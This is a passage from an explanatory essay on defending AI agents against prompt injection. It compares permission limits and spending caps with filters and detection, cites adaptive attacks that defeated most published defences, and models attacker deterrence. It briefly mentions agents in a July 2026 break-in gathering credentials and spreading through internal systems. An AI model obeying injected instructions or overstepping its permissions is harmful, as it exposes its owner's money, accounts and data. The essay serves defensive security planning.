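and prove that, against irreversible harm, neither detection nor the ability to undo an action can replace prevention.

The proof assumes that no review can stop the irreversible action in time. A payment held until the next morning doesn't fit, because the owner can still cancel it. Nagaraj and Lee also count removing an ability from the agent as prevention, and a narrow scope removes abilities. Their result is therefore a better argument against relying on alarms and backups than against limiting what an agent can do. They add that removing an ability works against attackers of any skill, whereas detection has to keep improving as attackers do.

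Limits also block some legitimate work. Suppose the purchasing assistant saves its owner $3,000 a year, and tight permissions make it fail one job in ten. The permissions then cost $300 a year in lost work, more than the $200 expected loss in the original example. That owner would do better with no limits, and better still with a good filter that rarely interrupts the assistant. Christodorescu and colleagues see the same conflict between giving an agent enough access to perform well and restricting it to the least it needs.

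As in the first example, prevention also reduces every part of the loss, including losses the owner hasn't thought of. If the attacker never takes over the assistant, it doesn't matter that the owner forgot about a password somebody emailed to the office six years ago. And when a developer fixes a flaw in the assistant's model, thousands of owners become safer without doing anything.

### How well injection defences work

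The strength of this case depends on how often the guards fail. Developers guard against prompt injection in two main ways. They can train the model to ignore injected instructions, usually alongside filters that look for attacks in what it reads. Or they can build a system around the model that controls which actions it can take after reading untrusted text.

Training and filtering have improved a lot. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that an automated attacker that tried many variations succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser. Anthropic said that even 1% was a meaningful risk.

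Research defences against prompt injection and related attacks did much worse when attackers adapted to them. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Newer defences may hold up better, but a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop attackers who adapt to it.

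Christodorescu and colleagues explain why such scores can mislead. Training a model never to do something makes the action unlikely for the kinds of input the developers tested, but an attacker can search for an input that makes the model behave differently. The researchers doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on such a model.

Defences that rely on system design put fixed rules outside the model. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which labels every agent, tool and database with security attributes and tracks how information moves between them. It then applies its rules to block an action, allow it or prompt the user to decide. On two benchmarks, no attacks succeeded, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection.

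Other designs reduce agents' usefulness more. Ji and colleagues report that IsolateGPT, which puts each tool in a separate compartment, completed up to 34% fewer tasks. CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich, has a model turn the owner's request into a program before it reads any untrusted text, then checks where each piece of data goes. Its developers reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

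SEAgent's zero was also measured on benchmark attacks, but its rules are fixed, so an attacker can't change them by persuasion. They would have to find something harmful that the rules allow, or a label that somebody got wrong. SEAgent's guarantees also assume that the tools are trustworthy and that agents overstep only when an outsider prompts them, so they don't cover accidents like the one at PocketOS.

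These designs make the two strategies harder to separate. Like Progent, SEAgent limits what a model can do after an injected instruction has misled it, but it doesn't prevent the model from being misled. This applies narrow scope to each action as it happens. Much of the best evidence for "defences against prompt injection" is therefore also evidence for lowering value.

### Two hundred attempts

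If a guard fails 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 200 gets through is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 98%

| Guard's failure rate | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 63% |

Automation makes the right-hand column realistic. Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, reports that the campaign took ten days, averaging about 1,900 servers a day, and the victims paid for most of it.

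With a total cap of $200, the worst case is the same after one attempt or 10,000, as long as the cap holds. If four of the 200 attempts succeed, the attacker still can't take more than $200 altogether.

The calculation is unfair to guards in one respect, because it assumes that nobody reacts to the failed attempts. Suppose each attempt gets through with probability *f*, and each blocked attempt has a probability *q* of raising an alarm that makes the owner cut the attacker off. The attacker then succeeds before being cut off with probability

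*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *q*)

even if they would otherwise have kept trying forever. With *f* at 2% and *q* at 10%, this is 17%. If half of the blocked attempts lead to a cut-off, it falls to 4%. A mediocre alarm can therefore do more than a large improvement in the filter.

The alarm has to be where repeated attempts are visible, though. If an attacker sends one email to each of 200 owners, each owner sees only one attempt and has no earlier failure to learn from. The mail provider or the assistant's developer may see the whole series, so they are better placed to stop it. The attacker must also be unable to return under another name.

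Detection can come too late even when it works. Hugging Face says that AI-assisted monitoring exposed the July 2026 break-in, in which agents took many thousands of actions. By the time it was exposed, the agents had collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alarms to reach someone within minutes on any day. According to Bot Mutiny, engineers at Northflank reviewed an alarm after one minute and made a first repair 19 minutes after it arrived, but they still had to tell customers to replace every secret.

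A cap is software, so it can fail too. Earlier examples included a counter that simultaneous requests could get past and a merchant check that treated two sellers with the same name as one. Someone who takes over the owner's account at the payment service may also be able to raise the limit.

A cap is easier to guard than a language model. The program that enforces it compares two numbers and never reads a seller's email, so clever wording has no effect on it. Programmers can test that comparison thoroughly or even prove it correct. But many customers share the program. If 10,000 assistants use one payment service, a flaw there could remove all 10,000 caps at once.

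### When finding and repairing flaws deters attackers

Guards can also improve over time if developers keep finding flaws and fixing them. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove that this process can finish for a fixed, finite list of possible attacks, as long as every remaining attack has some lasting chance of discovery, each repair works, and later updates don't undo it.

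Testing and repair finish much sooner if one repair covers a whole family of attacks. In one example, each round of testing picks one attack at random. With 1,000 attacks that each need a separate repair, finishing takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten families of 100, and one repair fixes a whole family, it takes about 29. But if the list of attacks keeps growing, for instance because models can read longer texts, developers may eventually fix each attack yet always have at least one left to fix.

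Since some flaws always remain, it matters whether anyone will bother to look for them. Majumdar and Chavan study this with a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. Here the defender, say the assistant's developer, first decides how much to invest in finding flaws and in repairing them. The attacker sees this and decides how much effort to spend. Both then race to find the same flaw. If the developer wins, there is no compromise. If the attacker wins, they profit until the developer repairs the flaw. Let

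- *F* be the developer's rate of finding the flaw, so that 0.05 a day means 20 days on average;
- *R* the rate of repair after a compromise, so that 0.1 a day means ten days on average;
- *v* the attacker's gain for each day that the flaw stays usable;
- *s* the amount that one unit of effort adds to the attacker's own rate of finding the flaw;
- *c* the cost of one unit of effort.

With *a* units of effort, the attacker wins the race with probability *sa* / (*sa* + *F*). The flaw then stays usable for 1/*R* days on average, so the expected profit is

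(*v* / *R*) × *sa* / (*sa* + *F*) − *ca*

The first bit of effort is the most productive, because each further bit adds less to the chance of winning. If even the first bit costs at least as much as it earns, the attacker does best not to start. That is the case when

*F* × *R* ≥ *v* × *s* / *c*

Suppose a unit of effort costs $1,000 and adds 0.1 a day to the attacker's rate, and a usable flaw earns $100 a day. The right side is then 0.01. If the developer takes 20 days to find the flaw and 10 to repair it, the left side is only 0.005, so the attack is worthwhile. The attacker does best by spending about $207, which gives a 29% chance of winning the race. Cutting the prize to $50 a day would deter the attack. The developer could get the same result by either finding or repairing flaws twice as fast.

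Lowering the value of what an agent holds therefore lowers the standard that the guards have to meet. The break-even cap led to the same conclusion from the owner's side.

The model makes strong assumptions. The attacker knows how much the defender has invested, cares only about profit, calculates it correctly and pays for all the effort in advance. There is one attacker and one flaw, and each side's chance of finding it stays constant from day to day. The numbers in the paper, like those above, are illustrative.

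The prize also grows with time, which suits a daily cap or a stolen model key but not a mailbox, which a thief can copy in minutes. If the attacker instead makes a single gain *G* on winning the race, the same reasoning gives

*F* ≥ *G* × *s* / *c*

If a thief can copy data at once, repairing the flaw faster does not deter the attack. The only ways left to deter it are to find the flaw first, make the search for it more expensive, or keep less data there.

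The defender's own loss doesn't affect whether the attacker is deterred, but it does affect whether deterrence is worth buying. If the repair rate is fixed and *L* is the defender's loss per day of compromise, full deterrence is worthwhile only when raising *F* by one unit costs no more than

*L* × *c* / (2 × *v* × *s*)

Guarding is therefore most worthwhile when the owner would lose a lot and the attacker would gain little. This is the case, for example, with business records that nobody else wants, at least when the attacker is after money.

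When attacks are very cheap, deterring them fully can cost more than it saves. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples with cheap attacks, the best plan spent all the additional money on repair. The defender's total cost was 4.10 units, compared with 6.57 under a plan that could improve only the search for flaws, and the expected time under compromise was 0.30 instead of 0.79. Because the cost of attacks has fallen so quickly, fast repair may deserve more of a developer's budget than it used to.

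### Dividing effort by asset

After the theft from Klue, Huntress's chief executive, Kyle Hanslovan, told Millward that the industry may need to reassess "exactly what data is expendable and what cannot be lost". An owner can do this for a single agent in five steps:

1. List everything the agent holds, including the ability to write in somebody's name.
2. Estimate what the owner would lose if someone copied, deleted or misused each item.
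3. Remove what the job doesn't need, and limit the rest with controls outside the agent. Skip any limit that costs more in lost work than it saves.
4. Add up the losses that remain, and judge each guard by how much it reduces their expected total.
5. Treat the services and logins that can lift those limits as items to guard in their own right.

The purchasing assistant started with a 2% yearly chance of a compromise that would cost $10,000, with $4,000 of the loss coming from the card and $6,000 from the mailbox. The table divides the mailbox loss into three parts, again with invented figures.

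| What the assistant holds | Loss without limits | Limit | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The card | $4,000 | A total cap and a list of approved sellers | $200 |
| Old mail and scanned documents | $2,500 | An archive that the assistant can't read | $300 |
| Password-reset messages | $1,500 | A separate address for the assistant | $0 |
| The ability to write to suppliers and customers | $2,000 | The separate address, and a delay on mail to new recipients | $1,000 |
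| Total | $10,000 | | $1,500 |

The limits reduce the expected loss from $200 a year to $30, a saving of $170. But the owner has to spend time approving larger purchases and checking delayed messages. If that takes two hours a year and the owner values an hour at $40, the limits cost $80 and are worth having. If it takes five hours, they cost $200 and the owner should drop the most annoying ones.

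A filter that costs $50 a year and halves the chance of a compromise would have saved $100 a year before the limits. It now saves only $15, so it is no longer worth buying. An owner who still wants to reduce the remaining $30 of expected yearly loss should look first at messages, which account for $20 of it. For example, customers could agree to phone before paying into a new bank account. This would protect them from the most expensive kind of false message without slowing any orders.

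The last step adds the risk that someone gets around the limits, either by stealing the owner's login or by breaking into the services that enforce them. If this has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cost the full $10,000, it adds $10 to the expected loss. That $10 is about 5% of the total before the owner sets any limits and 25% afterwards. It is therefore worth protecting the owner's logins for the bank and the mail host with a hardware security key, which is cheap and doesn't interfere with the assistant's work.

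The probabilities are guesses, and the owner should try a few others before spending much money. The division of effort also depends on how much of the loss the owner can limit. A law firm whose assistant has to read confidential client files might still face a loss of $500,000 after setting every sensible limit. The filter that saves the paper buyer $15 a year would save the firm $5,000. If the remaining risk is too high, the firm should keep those files away from the assistant and do that part of the work without it.
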